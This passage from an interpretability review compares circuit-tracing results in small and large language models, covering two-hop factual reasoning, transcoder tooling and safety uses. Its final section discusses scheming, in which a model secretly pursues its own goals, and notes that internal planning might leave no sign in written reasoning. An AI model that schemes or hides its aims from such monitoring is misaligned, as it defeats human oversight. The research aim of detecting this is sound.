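| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoders | Texas features are active before "say Austin" features in the graph |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | The model's own neurons | Suppressing Texas neurons gives other state capitals |

The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the steering. The researchers knew Haiku's six groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and some of the neurons fit their group only loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The steering results do not depend on these labels being exact. By changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron, which had a large effect across the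 whole dataset, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples.

### Harder two-step questions

Dallas, Texas and Austin often appear together in text, so even a small model has had many chances to learn these facts and the link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that a model can answer such a question because it saw the first and last items together in training, so they exclude questions where this might have happened. They would probably exclude the Dallas prompt, and the shortcuts in Haiku and Gemma show that the concern is realistic.

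Invented facts avoid the problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up statements such as "Kevin's favourite programming language is Python". The models could then often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language without writing out their reasoning. An 8B model can therefore internally combine a fact learned in fine-tuning with one it already knew. The paper does not establish how this ability changes with size.

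Size may help more with finding the intermediate item in a two-step question than with using it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) found that evidence for the first step grew with model size, while evidence for the second did not grow between 7B and 13B. To test the second step, the researchers strengthened a model's recall of the intermediate item and checked whether its answer became more consistent with its answer to the second question alone. This would happen half the time by chance. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, it happened 82% to 89% of the time at every size tested. But evidence for the second step was relatively strong for at most 19% of the question types. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), summarizing later studies, reports that models often retrieve the intermediate item correctly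 but their later layers fail to use it.

Large models also differ in how well they reason through several steps without writing them out. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models are not always better at this.

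### Failures that more training text could fix

The largest controlled comparison suggests that training data can matter more than size. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3B to 8B parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. In one test, the models were given the birth years of three people, told that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required both facts. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and none of the models reliably beat that. The 8B transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but they lost most of this advantage when it also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

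These were capable models, and one of the 8B designs matched Llama 3.1 8B on standard benchmarks with a fifteenth of its training tokens. Allen-Zhu blames training text with too few examples of reasoning over facts in the prompt, and recommends adding more early in pre-training. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work with artificial training text, models with fewer than 100 million parameters differed in how well they did multi-step retrieval, so some must have learned it. But the 8B study did not add reasoning examples to its web text, so the explanation remains untested at that size.

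The result does not contradict the Dallas circuits, because the two tests use different skills. The Dallas question draws on facts stored in the model's parameters, whereas Allen-Zhu's test requires the model to look up and connect facts it has just read. A circuit found for one kind of two-step question is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle the other.

### What open circuit tools can reach

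Small models might also seem simpler because of which tools exist and what researchers have chosen to study. In the joint overview, Lindsey and colleagues write that the behaviours and mechanisms studied in small models are "often less 'exciting'" than those in Haiku. For example, Llama 3.2 1B uses features that track where a clause ends to read fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the start of the next clause. Altering these features changes how the model continues the fragment.

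This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because researchers had mostly given small models simple tasks, while the published Haiku cases come from the minority of prompts on which the method worked well. But some behaviours are beyond small models. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to study written reasoning that works backwards from a suggested answer, as Haiku's did in the cosine problem, but Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggled with such tasks.

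The overview also describes ways the graphs can mislead. There is evidence that transformers represent numbers along a spiral and add them with a form of trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show features for particular combinations of numbers, because transcoders learn to preserve information but not its geometric arrangement. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can explain how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general.

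For a long time, the tools covered only small models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes software that handles models of up to 14B parameters, while the largest model in earlier open work had 2B. As of April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen still described open circuit research on models above 8B as rare and blamed the lack of transcoders for large models.

Two developments ease this limit. The transcoders that McDougall and colleagues published in December 2025 cover Gemma 3 models up to 27B, although the cross-layer version stops at 1B. Neuron-based tracing needs no transcoders, and *ADAG* (2026), from the group behind the Llama replication, made it efficient enough to run on Qwen3 32B. *ADAG* also traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs.

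Much of the work has stayed small, however. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained its own transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which automates the slow labelling and grouping of features, tested a single model on 15 existing graphs. It also began comparing neuron and transcoder versions of the capitals graphs. Such comparisons could show whether a difference between two models comes from the models or the tools.

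### Safety research on small models

Small models are useful for studying short chains of factual reasoning, concepts shared across languages, and lying on instruction. Models with 4B to 8B parameters are also useful for studying how a planned word influences the article before it, because boosting their planned-word features reveals the mechanism.

Longer plans and hidden aims are harder to study this way. Hanna and Ameisen connect planning to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goals. Researchers have caught models scheming by reading their written reasoning, but a model that plans well internally might leave no sign of scheming there. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14B, but this is weak evidence about larger models or those with more reinforcement learning. A hidden aim may also never show up in a single word, leaving no obvious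 output from which to start an attribution graph. They suggest starting instead from an internal direction for a broader action, such as refusing a request, but note that few researchers have tried this.

Neither parameter count nor benchmark scores reliably show whether a model has the mechanism under study. Allen-Zhu's models scored well on benchmarks but failed a two-step question a few sentences long. Researchers therefore need to check that a small model shows the behaviour before they look for its cause or report that the cause is missing. In Gemma 3, the 27B model uses the line break and the 12B model does not, so comparing their attribution graphs for the same couplets could show which step the smaller model lacks.
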